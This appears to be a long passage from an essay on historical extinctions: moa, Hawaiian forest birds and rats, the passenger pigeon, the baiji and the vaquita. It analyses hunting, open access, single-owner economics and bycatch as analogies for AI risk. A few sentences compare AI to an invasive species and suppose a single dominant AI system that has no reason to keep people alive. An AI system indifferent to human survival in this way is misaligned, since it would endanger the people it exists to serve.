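Moa bred slowly, as mammoths did, and the way people hunted them made it even harder for them to replace their losses. Ancient DNA from food remains suggests that the settlers took eggs and birds of all ages, and may have targeted males sitting on nests. In some species females may have outnumbered males by as much as three to one, so the loss of a male would have been especially damaging.

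The birds were also naive prey, meaning they did not treat a new kind of predator as dangerous because they had evolved without it. Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand's moa* notes that moa had no experience of a predator as efficient as a human. New Zealand had no large land mammals, and the moa's main enemy was a giant eagle. Wariness can evolve if birds that flee leave more young than those that don't, but this takes generations. Moa took years to mature and had only about a century to adapt.

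*Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, a wider comparison, found that large species were more likely to die out, as were flightless species on islands. Relative brain size made no significant difference. Greater intelligence apparently gave a bird species little protection, which is further reason to doubt that these extinctions resembled the contest of wits that Bostrom described.

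Fire probably contributed less to the extinction of moa than hunting did. Settlers burned large areas of South Island forest between about 1280 and 1450, and Holdaway and colleagues attribute the extinction to both hunting and habitat loss. Perry and colleagues consider habitat loss unlikely to have been the main cause. Plenty of suitable habitat remained when Europeans arrived, few moa species lived only in forest, and some preferred open country. Moa also disappeared quickly from the Dart River valley, which people had not deforested.

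In *Ecological dynamics of moa extinctions reveal convergent refugia*, Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues (2024) reconstructed how moa ranges shrank. The species differed a good deal in how they lived and when they died out, but their last populations ended up in the same cold, isolated mountains. These included Mount Aspiring in the South Island and the Ruahine Range in the North Island, according to Scimex's *Retracing the last places moa lived*. Moa probably disappeared first from the best lowland habitat, where people also preferred to live. Several of New Zealand's rarest flightless birds now survive in the same mountains.

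Perry and colleagues think that people stopped relying on moa some 30 to 50 years before the extinction, at about the time the remaining birds became too scarce to be worth a trip into the mountains. But people still travelled through remote country to collect other things, and the later butchery remains suggest that they carried moa meat home from further away. As on the continents, people had other food to live on, so they could go on killing the last animals they met.

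### Rats in the Hawaiian lowlands

Settlers killed most of New Zealand's moa themselves. In Hawaii, animals that people introduced may have done much of the damage, in places where nobody yet lived.

The main evidence comes from the ʻEwa Plain, a hot, dry stretch of limestone on the island of Oʻahu. *Avifaunal extinctions, vegetation change, and Polynesian impacts in prehistoric Hawai'i* (Athens, Tuggle and colleagues, 2002) reports pollen and charcoal counts from 32 samples of a core drilled from the bed of a pond there, where mud had settled in thin layers. For centuries the pollen came from a forest of palms, small trees and shrubs. Starting in about 1090, grasses and weedy plants of open ground replaced the forest within perhaps 50 to 100 years.

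In the core, charcoal first appears one or two samples after the forest began to decline, although researchers had usually blamed farmers and their fires for the loss of this kind of forest. The earliest particles are mostly very small, which suggests that the wind carried them from distant fires. Larger particles, a sign of nearby fires, become common only after about 1250. The 194 radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites on the plain also show very little human activity before then. Polynesians already lived elsewhere on Oʻahu when the forest began to decline, but they seem to have reached the plain more than a century later.

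Rats could have arrived well ahead of them. Athens and colleagues propose the following chain of events.

1. A canoe brought Pacific rats to Hawaii, either with the first settlers or soon afterwards.

2. The rats multiplied. A female can have four to six litters a year, with about four young in each, and the only native predators that might have eaten rats were a hawk and an eagle. Athens and colleagues think that rats could have filled Oʻahu within a decade or two.

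3. The rats ate seeds, fruit and seedlings, and perhaps stripped the bark from some trees. They may also have eaten insects that the plants needed for pollination.

4. The forest stopped replacing itself and gave way to open ground.

5. Birds that depended on the forest died out.

Using a model of Rapa Nui (Easter Island), Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo calculated that a single pair of rats feeding on palm nuts could have multiplied to more than 11 million in under 50 years, according to Archaeology's *Invasive Rats May Have Contributed to Deforestation of Rapa Nui* (2025).

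Two small islands off Molokaʻi are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Huelo is a steep pinnacle where surveys have found no rats, and old and young palms cover its top. Nearby Mōkapu has rats and very few palms, and surveyors found only one young palm there. In 1992, botanists discovered two shrubs of an unknown species on an almost inaccessible rock off another island. Pollen from this species is common in lowland mud from before people arrived. Two islands are a small sample and may differ in other ways, but both findings are what one would expect if rats had destroyed the lowland plants.

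The bird bones fit the theory less exactly. Athens and colleagues had 46 usable dates for bones from sinkholes in the plain. Before about 1000, the bones come from many kinds of birds, including extinct geese and a flightless rail. After that, they come only from a petrel, a type of seabird. Lowland settlements contain hardly any bones of land birds, although ducks and geese would have been good to eat. Athens and colleagues conclude that most of the land birds had gone before anyone on the plain could hunt them.

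### Doubts about the rats

Athens and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence shows what rats could have done but doesn't prove that they did it. The layers in the sinkholes are badly mixed. Bones at the surface can be more than a thousand years old, while bones of mice, which came with Europeans, are found in deep layers. The order of events is also uncertain. The land birds seem to disappear around 1000, but the forest at the pond began to decline around 1090. The dating errors are large enough to account for that gap, but the dates can't show that the forest declined first.

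The speed of the collapse is also hard to explain if rats only ate seeds, because a forest would then disappear no faster than its old trees died. A collapse within a century would require fairly short-lived trees, or rats that killed standing trees too. Pacific rats reached Palau and Guam in prehistoric times, but no such rapid collapse followed. Athens and colleagues suggest that Hawaiian plants, more than 90% of which grow nowhere else, may have had seeds unusually vulnerable to rats.

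The theory has nonetheless held up fairly well. Athens restated it in *Rattus exulans and the catastrophic disappearance of Hawai'i's native lowland forest* (2009), and Drake and Hunt (2009) accepted that rats probably had a catastrophic effect on some lowland forests. Hunt has since given people a larger role on Rapa Nui. In *Reassessing the role of Polynesian rats* (2025), Hunt and Lipo conclude that the palm forest was destroyed because people cleared it while rats stopped it from regenerating. Something similar may have happened in the parts of Hawaii where people farmed early.

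It is less clear that rats did much harm by eating eggs. Athens and colleagues found that Pacific rats mostly eat plants and seldom attack ground-dwelling birds unless they are starving, though rats that had stripped a forest of food might well have been starving. The survival of the petrels long after the forest had gone also suggests that rats did limited harm, since petrels should have been at least as vulnerable to them as the forest birds were. Across Polynesia, however, small ground-dwelling birds were among the most likely to die out, and Perry and colleagues class them as vulnerable to introduced mammals. New Zealand's losses before Europeans settled there included 30 kinds of bird and three kinds of frog, and hunting alone is unlikely to explain the loss of the frogs.

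A newer paper, *The "regime shift extinctions" hypothesis and mass extinction of waterbirds in Hawaiʻi* (Harmon, Price and Winter, 2026), attributes the loss of waterbirds to a combination of climate change, invasive species and changes in land use. According to the University of Hawaiʻi (2026), the researchers found no evidence that Hawaiians had hunted any waterbird to extinction, and they place most of the damaging changes either before Polynesians arrived or after outsiders had suppressed Hawaiian land management.

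This agrees with the shortage of bird bones in lowland settlements. But Athens and colleagues think people arrived between 800 and 1000, and four of the ducks and geese they dated, along with the rail, may have lived that late. At least those species probably did not die out before settlement. If people arrived with rats at about that time, their arrival could have caused the extinctions without any hunting.

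### What the settlers could have known

Moa hunters had a better chance than mammoth hunters of noticing that their prey was disappearing. The decline in the lowlands took less than a long lifetime, and moa were a rare luxury for several decades before the last ones died. People also travelled widely around the country, so news of empty hunting grounds could have spread. But like the mammoth hunters, they may have thought that more animals remained elsewhere.

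Māori eventually understood the loss well. *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis* uses ancestral sayings about lost animals as evidence of how people saw the early extinctions and how they developed rules for conservation. But sayings passed down for centuries are hard to date, and they can't show whether anyone foresaw the extinction.

Māori communities can temporarily close a place or a food to harvesting by placing a rāhui on it, and Hawaiian chiefs could impose a similar ban, or kapu. Related customs exist elsewhere in Polynesia, so the first settlers of New Zealand may have brought the idea with them. If they did, there is little sign that they applied it to moa, since the remains of their meals show that they ate the eggs, the young and the nesting males. The rules that later protected other animals may have come partly from the experience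 of losing the moa.

Ordinary restraint would not have saved the moa. *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence of human arrival?* (Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues, 2025) estimates that settlers took only 4% to 6% of the birds and 2.5% to 12% of the eggs each year. In its model, moa survived only if people left at least half of the country alone and took no more than 1% of the birds a year. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025) reports the researchers' view that keeping to those limits would have been extremely difficult, given how Polynesian society was organised and how much people relied on wild food, especially in the south. Like mammoths, moa were also an open-access resource.

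The settlers also had selfish reasons to want moa to last. Bunbury and colleagues found that the South Island's human population fell between about 1380 and 1420, as moa ran out and the climate cooled, and that people moved to the North Island, where crops grew better. *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* links the loss of easy prey to more warfare and to the building of fortified villages. The moa hunters had a great deal to lose, so indifference is a poor description of them. They had no collective way to limit the hunting, and in that respect the case looks structural.

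The people who brought rats to Hawaii could hardly have known what would follow. The rats damaged the forest on the ʻEwa Plain before anyone settled there, and the first families to arrive may never have learned that it had existed. Later Hawaiians took good care of the wetlands they farmed, and Harmon and colleagues think the now-endangered waterbirds were probably most abundant just before Europeans arrived. By then, however, no amount of care could have removed the rats. People carried the rats to Hawaii, but after the landing the harm no longer depended on anything people did. This makes the rats a closer match than the moa hunt for comparisons of AI to an invasive species. To keep Hawaii free of rats, every crew would have had to keep them off its canoe, because one pregnant female could have been enough to start the population.

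## The passenger pigeon and hunting for the market

Passenger pigeons died out in a country with newspapers, legislatures and game laws, so historians know far more about who killed them, and what those people expected to happen, than they do about the moa's hunters. The birds lived in the forests of eastern North America and once numbered three to five billion, about a quarter of the continent's land birds. Hundreds of millions remained in the early 1870s. The last well-documented wild birds died around 1900, and the last captive one, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo in September 1914.

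### What the railway changed

Blockstein and Tordoff, in *Gone forever* (1985), trace both the abundance and the collapse to the pigeons' habit of living in enormous crowds. The birds fed mainly on acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts, which trees produce in huge quantities in some years and hardly at all in others. Flocks flew hundreds of miles until they found a heavy crop, and in spring they nested beside it. The largest carefully recorded nesting, in Wisconsin in 1871, covered 850 square miles and held at least 135 million adults. Each nest contained a single egg. Foxes, hawks and raccoons preyed on the colonies, but there were never enough of them in one place to make much difference, and the pigeons usually nested somewhere else the next year.

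This defence worked only against predators that couldn't follow the flocks. In 1830 the United States had 23 miles of railway track. By the Civil War it had more than 30,000, and the journey from New York to Chicago had fallen from six weeks to less than two days. News of a nesting spread by telegraph, and professional hunters, known as pigeoners, could reach almost any large colony by train and send the birds back to the cities in barrels. In 1881 they used wagons to reach a colony more than 100 miles from the nearest station.

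There were never very many professional pigeon hunters. *Large-scale live capture of Passenger Pigeons Ectopistes migratorius for sporting purposes* (Hume, 2015) gives 600 in 1874 and 1,200 in 1881. Their main tool was a net, which people had used on pigeons since at least the 1600s. The trapper hid in a hut of branches and jerked a string to make a tethered decoy, the "stool pigeon", flap its wings as if it were landing to feed. When the flock came down, he released the net. A good catch was 30 or 40 dozen birds.

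Estimates of the total killed vary widely. For the great nesting at Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878, Hume cites about 1.1 million birds taken there and at smaller colonies nearby, a quarter of them alive, for use as targets in shooting contests. Blockstein and Tordoff give 1.5 million dead birds shipped by rail alone, and think that up to 10 million may have died. The journalist Emerson Hough calculated 14.8 million in a single month from the reported number of railway carloads, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Passing of Our National (Extinct) Bird* (2014). Mongabay's *One of the most dramatic extinctions in recent times* (2014) reports that Michigan had lost its pigeons by 1889.

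Blockstein and Tordoff doubt that netting adults would have been enough to wipe out the species, because the rest of the colony went on nesting. They put more weight on the disruption of nesting. Dealers valued the fat nestlings more than the adults, and hunters knocked them out of the nests with poles or burned or felled the trees to get them. Local people and visiting sportsmen fired shotguns among the nests, and whole colonies sometimes abandoned their eggs. This went on for about 20 years, roughly twice the lifetime of a pigeon, so most adults died without replacing themselves.

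### Whether the pigeon had a hidden weakness

Farmers and loggers were clearing the eastern forests over the same decades, and some biologists have blamed them more than the hunters. They argue that professional hunters would have given up as the birds became harder to find. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, tested this with 6,000 versions of a population model, each with different assumptions about hunting, forest loss, disturbed colonies and how fast the birds bred. In the model, the commercial catch shrank as the number of birds fell. Forest clearing roughly halved the breeding habitat by 1900 and generally lowered the population. But the population fell to 1,000 females, which Stanton treated as extinction in practice, in only 467 versions, all of which included commercial hunting. Among those 467, forest loss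 accounted for almost none of the difference in risk.

Extinction was not inevitable in the model. Even with commercial hunting, the average chance of falling that low was only about 1%. The versions most at risk had a peak catch of more than four million birds a year, at the high end of estimates from the time. Stanton had no data on whether small flocks had extra trouble breeding, so the model leaves this out. If they did, the model understates the danger.

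Two teams have studied the pigeons' DNA for signs that the species was vulnerable. In *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (2014), Hung, Shaner and colleagues estimated its effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that their estimate was only about 330,000 birds, roughly one ten-thousandth of the number alive in the 1800s. Hung and colleagues concluded that the pigeon population had gone through enormous booms and crashes, much as locust populations do. According to *Huge population fluctuations could have preceded passenger pigeon extinction* (2014), they suspect that the population was already declining naturally by the late 1800s, when hunting was most intense.

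Murray, Soares and colleagues explain the low diversity differently in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity* (2017). Natural selection works very efficiently in a huge population. When a useful mutation spreads, it carries the neighbouring stretch of DNA with it, and the variation in that stretch disappears. A species can therefore have low diversity because it was abundant. The team found that some regions of the genome were much less diverse than others, which fits selection better than a population crash, since a crash would have affected the whole genome. Using mitochondrial DNA from 41 birds, they estimated an effective population of 13 million and found that it had been stable for the previous 20,000 years. The margin of error is wide, from 2 million to 58 million, but even the low end is well above the earlier estimate.

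Murray's team probably has the stronger case, since it looked at where along the genome diversity was low and the earlier study did not. Low diversity may still have left the birds with fewer ways to adapt to hunters, though 20 or 30 years was very little time for any bird to adapt. If Hung and colleagues are right about the crashes, the pigeon had recovered from all the earlier ones. Hunting was the new factor, as it was for the ice age mammals.

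Another suggestion is that pigeons needed the stimulation of a large colony to breed, so the species was doomed once its numbers fell below some threshold. Blockstein and Tordoff reply that a few pairs had always nested alone or in small groups, that some bred in captivity, and that many of the last birds collected were young. They think small groups bred but lost nearly all their chicks, because a single white egg in an open nest had no large colony to protect it.

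Roberts, Jarić and Solow (2017), in *On the functional extinction of the Passenger Pigeon*, checked the threshold idea against museum collections. If the birds had stopped breeding years before the last of them died, collectors should have stopped finding eggs well before they stopped finding birds. The usable records from 1890 on are six eggs, the latest from 1897, and 27 skins and other remains, the latest from 1900. That gap could easily be due to chance. The test would almost certainly have detected an end to breeding by 1894, but had only about a one in four chance of detecting an end in 1895. Roberts and colleagues infer that controls on hunting might still have saved the species late in its decline. That is a little optimistic, because an egg shows that a pair laid it, but not how many chicks other pairs raised.

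### The warnings and the laws

In 1857 Ohio's legislature considered a bill to protect the pigeon. A select committee of the state senate reported that the bird "needs no protection", according to Hornaday, in *Our Vanishing Wild Life* (1913). The committee's reasons were that the pigeon was wonderfully prolific, had vast northern forests to breed in and was always on the move. (Ohio History Connection's *Now for Number 5* attributes the phrase to the ornithologist J. M. Wheaton, commenting in 1860 on an Ohio law of 1857 that did protect other birds and mammals. Perhaps Wheaton was repeating the committee.)

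The committee had some grounds for confidence, since people had been killing pigeons for centuries without any obvious effect. But pigeons raised few young, although Hough recalled that everybody had assumed there were six or eight to a nest. When conservationists warned the trade, a Chicago game dealer replied that nobody could exterminate the pigeon while large enough forests remained. Michigan's pigeons were nearly gone in 1883, although the state was still well wooded.

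Regular counts of the birds could have revealed the trouble much earlier, but nobody was counting in the 1850s. Stanton applied today's criteria for threatened species to the simulated populations that died out. By 1855, two years before the Ohio committee reported, more than 90% of them already qualified as threatened, and on average they qualified continuously for 43 years before extinction. The rate of decline was almost the only warning sign, while the total still looked enormous.

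Several states passed laws in the 1870s and 1880s. Michigan banned netting within about two miles of a nesting. Stanton says the restrictions were largely ignored, and Blockstein and Tordoff say that colonies abandoned their nests even more often after the bans on shooting near them. The authorities prosecuted a few poor trappers and left the big dealers alone. Each state's laws also applied only within its borders, which the pigeons, the pigeoners and the barrels of birds all crossed. In 1900 Congress passed the Lacey Act, the first of the federal laws that now protect wild birds.

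Hume found that much of the public protest against pigeon shooting in the 1870s was about its cruelty and had little to do with extinction. In 1881 a trapper contracted to supply 20,000 wild pigeons for a shooting tournament at Coney Island organised by the New York State Association for the Protection of Fish and Game. The association defended itself by pointing to its work enforcing the game laws. Hume suggests that its members either didn't care about the pigeon, because farmers regarded it as a pest, or didn't realise it was in danger.

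Full indifference to the birds' survival and ignorance of the danger to them were probably both common. In 1857, the people who allowed the killing to go on sincerely believed that it could do no lasting harm. By the 1880s, anyone in the trade could see that the birds were disappearing, but the trade went on killing them. Unlike the mammoth and moa hunters, these people lived under governments that could have restricted the hunt, although probably only if several states had acted together or Congress had acted.

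### Why sparing a bird did not pay

Like mammoths and moa, the pigeons were an open-access resource, so a hunter who spared a bird mostly left it for somebody else. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade tragedy and the commons* credits the economist H. Scott Gordon with working out the consequences of open access in 1954, before Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968.

Suppose a day's hunting costs $2 in wages, nets and ice, and a pigeon sells for one cent (both figures are invented). A hunter has to catch 200 birds a day to break even. While birds are plentiful enough for each hunter to catch 1,000 a day, each makes a daily profit of $8, and others join in. Their hunting thins out the birds, and the daily catch falls. When it reaches 200, people stop joining because hunting no longer makes a profit.

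If the catch falls in proportion to the number of birds, hunters only break even when a fifth of the birds remain. The population may then hold steady, since hunting any harder would lose money. Johnston (2005), in *The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use*, stresses that open access does not generally lead to extinction, contrary to popular belief. It does when the last animals stay cheap to kill.

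Passenger pigeons gathered in huge colonies, which kept them cheap to hunt even as their numbers fell. A trapper could fill his nets about as fast at a colony of one million birds as at a colony of a hundred million, and he could learn by telegraph where the colonies were. So the daily catch hardly fell until very few colonies were left. An economics exercise from the University of Ottawa uses the passenger pigeon to illustrate a population that shrinks by itself once it falls below a certain size. If the pigeon had such a threshold, hunting had to stay profitable only until the population reached it, rather than down to the last birds.

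Low prices didn't protect the birds. In the mid-1870s the market was so full that dead pigeons sometimes fetched less than the cost of shipping them, and trappers responded by catching more of them alive for the shooting contests. Farmers and sportsmen, meanwhile, didn't need to sell anything. *Markets and biodiversity loss* compares the pigeon with the American bison and the Atlantic bluefin tuna, and argues that neither a very high nor a very low price can ensure that a species survives. (A porpoise that drowns in a net set for fish usually has no price at all.)

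Robert Whaples, in a review for the Independent Institute of Joel Greenberg's history of the pigeon, doubts that the extinction was a tragedy of the commons. He argues that the valuable resource was the farmland, and that the pigeons were in the way. In 1867 an Iowa farmer sowed three acres of wheat, and a flock ate every grain before he could cover it. Whaples's argument helps explain why so few people defended the birds. It is less convincing about the pigeoners, who travelled hundreds of miles to forests where nobody was growing wheat and lost their trade when the pigeons ran out.

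### Why a single owner might also choose extinction

If competition is the problem, an obvious remedy is to give the animals to one owner. *Whales for Sale*, a textbook discussion, argues that nobody worries about chickens going extinct, because the people who own them want to have some next year.

Owning a whole species doesn't always give the owner a reason to preserve it. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark 1973), which treats a stock of animals as an investment that has to compete with other investments. Cherfas, a science journalist who had wondered why whalers were destroying their own livelihood, sums up the argument as "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea". Suppose a company owns every whale of some species, and the stock is worth $1 million and grows by 5% a year. The company can sell $50,000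 worth of whales every year, forever, without reducing the stock. Or it can kill them all now, invest the $1 million at 10%, and collect $100,000 a year, forever. Killing them now is also more profitable than leaving them to multiply. After 20 years the untouched stock would be worth about $2.7 million, while the invested money would have grown to about $6.7 million.

Extinction is the profitable choice only if two conditions hold. The first is that the animals breed more slowly than the owner's money would grow elsewhere, even when they are scarce and have plenty of food. A species might grow by 14% a year when rare, with growth slowing steadily to zero as the population fills its habitat. An owner who can earn 10% elsewhere would sell most of the animals but keep about a seventh of the full population, because below that level sparing another animal returns more than 10% a year. If the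 species can never grow by more than 5% a year, sparing an animal never returns 10%, however small the population gets.

Second, the last animals must be worth more than they cost to catch. If finding the last few whales takes months at sea, the company will leave them alone, however slowly they breed. Sinn (1982) showed that under an assumption taken from Gordon's work, even a very slow-growing species need not be wiped out. In the example, the price of a whale also stays the same, even if every whale is sold at once. If the owner instead expects the price to rise by 6% a year, keeping the stock earns about 11%, and the whales are safe for the time being.

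Someone who owned all the passenger pigeons would at least have had a reason to stop hunters from felling the nesting trees, which destroyed future catches. Stanton thinks commercial hunting could have continued if hunters had killed fewer birds, wasted less and left the nests alone. But an owner who also had to compensate farmers for their wheat might have decided the pigeons were not worth keeping. Ending the competition among hunters saves a species only if whoever is left in charge has a reason to keep it. Similarly, replacing many competing AI systems with a single one would save people only if that system had a reason to keep them.

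## River dolphins and porpoises killed in nets set for fish

The baiji, a dolphin, lived only in the Yangtze and neighbouring waters in eastern China. The vaquita, a small porpoise, lives only in the northern Gulf of California in Mexico. Both species collapsed mainly through bycatch, the death of animals in gear set for something else. Pigeoners wanted the birds they killed, but hardly anybody has wanted a dead baiji or vaquita. Scientists measured both declines as they happened, published the figures and asked governments to step in. The baiji is now almost certainly extinct, and a 2025 survey found perhaps seven to ten vaquitas.

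### How nets go on killing a rare animal

A gillnet is a long wall of nylon mesh that hangs in the water. A fish pushes its head through the mesh and can't back out because the thread catches behind its gills. A vaquita porpoise gets tangled in the same mesh, can't reach the surface to breathe, and drowns. Vaquitas produce a nearly continuous series of clicks and listen for the echoes (Jaramillo-Legorreta et al., 2019, *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)*), but evidently this doesn't reliably protect them from thin nylon nets.

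Hunting often slows when the animals become hard to find, but bycatch doesn't, because the number of nets depends on what the fish are worth and not on how many porpoises are left. If nets kill a third of all vaquitas each year when there are 600, they will kill about a third each year when there are 60, and the fishers will land just as many shrimp. Unlike mammoth hunters, who could outlast their prey by eating something else, the fishers never depended on the porpoises.

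Any one fisher could also easily overlook the deaths. A population of 60 that shrinks by a third in a year loses about 20 animals, spread across all the boats in the area. Most crews could probably fish for a season without drowning one.

### The search for the baiji

Caixin's *What Killed the Yangtze River?* (2018) puts the baiji population at about 6,000 in the 1950s, but that can only be a rough guess because the first quantitative survey took place in 1979–81. That survey estimated about 400 animals. *The Yangtze River dolphin or baiji (Lipotes vexillifer)* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2003) describes three later surveys that used many boats at once. Crews saw 17 animals in 1997, seven in 1998 and four in 1999. The researchers concluded that at least 13 were alive and roughly estimated the decline at 10% a year. At that rate, 400 animals would still have numbered more than 60 in 1997,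 so either the decline was steeper or the boats missed most of the survivors.

In November and December 2006 an international team spent six weeks travelling up and down the river between Yichang and Shanghai. The route covered the baiji's whole historical range in the main channel, nearly 1,700 km. Observers on several vessels watched the surface while other equipment listened for the animals underwater. They saw finless porpoises, the river's other small cetacean, day after day, but no baiji. Samuel Turvey, a zoologist on the survey, and his colleagues published the result in 2007 under the title *First human-caused extinction of a cetacean species?*

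The boats had missed many side channels and tributaries, so researchers went back in 2008 and interviewed 599 people in fishing communities. Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Spatial and temporal extinction dynamics in a freshwater cetacean*, report that about 60% had seen a baiji, and that their last sightings were in the mid-1980s on average. Only 33 of the 406 sightings they collected dated from 2000 or later. The sightings showed that baiji had become rarer along the whole river without abandoning any large part of it, contrary to a common belief among conservationists that the last ones were confined to a few "hotspots". Reserves covering a few stretches could therefore have protected them only some of the time.

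Nobody knows exactly what share of the deaths each cause accounts for. Zhang and colleagues attribute 40% of known deaths in the 1990s to illegal electric fishing, which stuns fish by passing a current through the water. They name explosions used to keep shipping channels open as another main cause. In *Yangtze River Dolphin (Baiji)*, the Cetacean Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) considers bycatch the probable main cause, particularly on "rolling hooks", long lines hung with hooks that snag whatever passes.

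Shipping may have done more harm than the recorded deaths suggest. The Chinese Academy of Sciences quotes a researcher who blames vessel traffic above all for the decline of the finless porpoise, partly because engine noise disrupts its echolocation. If noise makes an animal feed badly, its body won't show a wound. There is no comparable estimate for dams, but the Gezhouba Dam cut off the upstream end of the baiji's range in 1981, and dams have reduced the river's fish. Inbreeding does not seem to have been responsible. *Considerable MHC Diversity Suggests That the Functional Extinction of Baiji Is Not Related to Population Genetic Collapse* found that the baiji still had considerable diversity in a group of immune genes.

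### A rescue plan that came too late

China began passing protective laws in the late 1970s. It banned harmful fishing methods and created reserves along the river, but officials found the rules difficult or impossible to enforce. Experts disagreed for years about whether to concentrate on the river or move the remaining baiji to breed in Tian'e-Zhou, a 21 km oxbow lake beside the Yangtze. Four major workshops produced reports on the baiji, and the 1997 Los Angeles Times article *China's River Dolphins Face Doom* quoted a Chinese researcher's warning that time was running out.

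Only one baiji was ever brought to the lake. In the winter of 1995, a researcher and a few dozen fishermen searched for a month and caught a female on the last day. She died 168 days later, with a fishing net around her snout and an empty stomach. Caixin reports she had tried to escape when a summer flood joined the lake to the river. The Natural History Museum in London says she died in fishing gear that nobody had removed from the reserve. A male baiji, Qi Qi, lived for 22 years in a dolphinarium in Wuhan, but his keepers never paired him with an adult female.

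Supporters revived the plan in 2004 with a detailed budget. In EDGE of Existence's *Too late for the baiji?* (2007), Turvey describes spending most of two years trying to raise the money. He found it almost impossible to get any major conservation organisation to offer more than another meeting. On the 2006 survey he saw fishermen openly using rolling hooks, which had been illegal for two decades, and stopping to sell fish to the scientists. Fishing seemed as common inside the baiji reserves as outside them.

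### Counting the last vaquitas

The vaquita's decline is better documented. The figures below up to 2018 are estimates of the whole population, and those from 2023 onward are estimates of how many different animals observers saw in one study area.

| Year | Vaquitas |
|---|---|
| 1997 | about 567 |
| 2008 | about 245 |
| 2015 | about 60 |
| 2018 | fewer than 20 |
| 2023 | 8–12 seen |
| 2024 | 6–8 seen |
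| 2025 | 7–10 seen |

The 1997 figure comes from the first full survey (Saving Seafood, 2025). For the recent figures, observers review their sightings together and agree how likely each possible total is, because the usual statistical methods give very uncertain answers with so few animals left (Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2025, *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025*). In 2025 they put the probability that the total was between 7 and 10 at 67%.

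These are minimum numbers. Vaquitas swim in and out of the study area, and in a moderate wind and swell, even expert observers may spot only about 20% of those directly in the ship's path. The small rise since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the population is growing. But the population can't still be falling by 45% a year, the rate researchers had estimated several years earlier. At that rate, a population of 20 in 2018 would have disappeared by 2025. The survey team also saw at least one or two calves. Sea Shepherd's *Report of the Campaign for Visual Observer Training and Photographing of Vaquita* (2026) adds only three sightings in bad weather.

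### What each protection achieved

Many of the nets are set for totoaba, a large fish that is also endangered. Its swim bladder is a valued ingredient in Chinese medicine and can sell for as much as $10,000 in Asia, according to Martinez and Morland (2026), in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*. The illegal totoaba fishery revived around 2010. Fishers presumably receive only part of the final price, but it is enough for them to risk arrest and the confiscation of their nets.

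Fishing bans alone did little to stop the vaquita's decline. Mexico agreed on a refuge for the vaquita in 2005 and prohibited fishing in it, but underwater recorders there picked up 34% fewer vaquita clicks each year from 2011 to 2015. In 2015 the government banned gillnets across the vaquita's whole range for two years and paid fishers $74 million in compensation. The population still fell by an estimated 47% between 2017 and 2018 (cited in Rojas-Bracho and colleagues, 2022), although with so few animals the true change could have been anything from an 80% fall to a 13% rise. Mexico adopted stricter rules in 2020 but never fully carried them out.

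Removing nets protects animals only until someone sets new ones. El Imparcial's *Claudia Sheinbaum invitó que funcionarios de Medio Ambiente y Pesca acudieran a explicar las medidas* (2026) reports that crews were still pulling gillnets out of the upper gulf in August 2026, eleven years after the emergency ban.

In late 2017 a team called VaquitaCPR tried to catch vaquitas and keep them in sea pens until the gulf was safe. The team released a young female because she showed signs of stress. An adult female died soon after capture, and the team gave up. Its one lasting success was showing that researchers could recognise individual vaquitas from photographs.

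Concrete blocks have worked better. In 2022 the Mexican navy began sinking blocks with hooks that snag nets in the "Zero Tolerance Area", a small zone where the government had banned fishing and boats. It later added blocks in an extension beside it. A fisher who sets a gillnet there is likely to lose it, whether or not a patrol is nearby. Cárdenas-Hinojosa and colleagues report that fishermen avoid the area, and 80% of the 2025 sightings were inside it. But the two zones cover only 12% of the vaquita's 2015 range, and mothers with calves also use unprotected water to the northwest. The blocks also don't fully explain the slower decline, since surveys in 2019 and 2021 had already suggested it. By 2018 the survivors had gathered in a small area near the town of San Felipe, and perhaps fewer of them were running into nets.

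In October 2026 Mexico cut the area of the gillnet ban by 86%, to 1,562 square kilometres. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife while letting fishermen make a better living. Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, a leading vaquita biologist who sits on the government's advisory committee, hoped the ban would be easier to enforce in a smaller area. Another biologist, Gerardo Ceballos, told Reuters that the government was giving in to interest groups and lacked the capacity to police even the smaller area.

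*Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, argues that the new rules open most of the vaquita's remaining habitat to gillnets. The group also says Mexico had been enforcing the ban in only one area. If so, the immediate change at sea may be smaller than the 86% figure suggests. But the rules make some gillnet fishing legal again, and a later government would find it harder to stop.

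### Too little power or too little concern

Better forecasting could hardly have saved these animals. ORCA's *Tiny calves bring cautious hope for the vaquita* notes that the International Whaling Commission issued its first "extinction alert" for the vaquita. If the danger was so well known, either nobody could remove it or the people who could didn't care enough to do so.

Closing the Yangtze to fishing was difficult, but the Chinese government had the power to do it. Fishers worked along more than a thousand kilometres of river, and the laws against their worst methods had little effect. As late as 2018 a senior fisheries official said that governing an entire river basin in this way had no precedent anywhere. By then China had already closed one tributary, the Chishui, to fishing for ten years and paid owners about $23,800 per boat. It began a ten-year ban on the Yangtze itself in 2021.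 There are now about 1,400 finless porpoises, up from about 1,040 in 2012. The government might have been able to do something similar in the 1990s, although the country was much poorer then and its fishers had fewer other ways to earn a living.

The plan to move the baiji is a fairer test of how much people cared, because it didn't require anyone to control the fishers. It needed boats, money and a lake without nets. It might still have failed, since most captive baiji died quickly, but its supporters never got the means to try it properly. Too little concern, both in China and abroad, therefore explains much of the failure to save the baiji.

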